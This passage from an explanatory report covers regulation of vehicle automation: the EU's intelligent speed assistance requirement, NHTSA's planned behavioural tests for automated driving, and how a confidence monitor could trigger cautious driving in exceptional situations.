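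Intelligent speed assistance, which the European Union has required in all new cars since July 2024, is a more modest system. It determines the speed limit from cameras, map data or both, and warns the driver or resists acceleration above the limit. The driver can override it. Under the EU rules, it is assessed by how reliably it finds the correct limit on real roads, and it does not have to detect signs unlike its training data. Discarding a doubtful reading is more reasonable here than in a driverless car, because the driver can still read the sign.

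The United States is still preparing performance standards for automated driving. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" and objective tests for them, and wants to finish before the president's current term ends. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million consortium that will gather data for the standards.

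These plans focus on what the vehicle does, so they would not require any particular monitor. An opinion article in Streetsblog USA argues that the tests should include exceptional situations, and that manufacturers should demonstrate what a car does when its confidence drops. A similarity monitor could trigger the cautious behaviour in such a test. The car would pass or fail on whether it detected the situation in time and responded safely.
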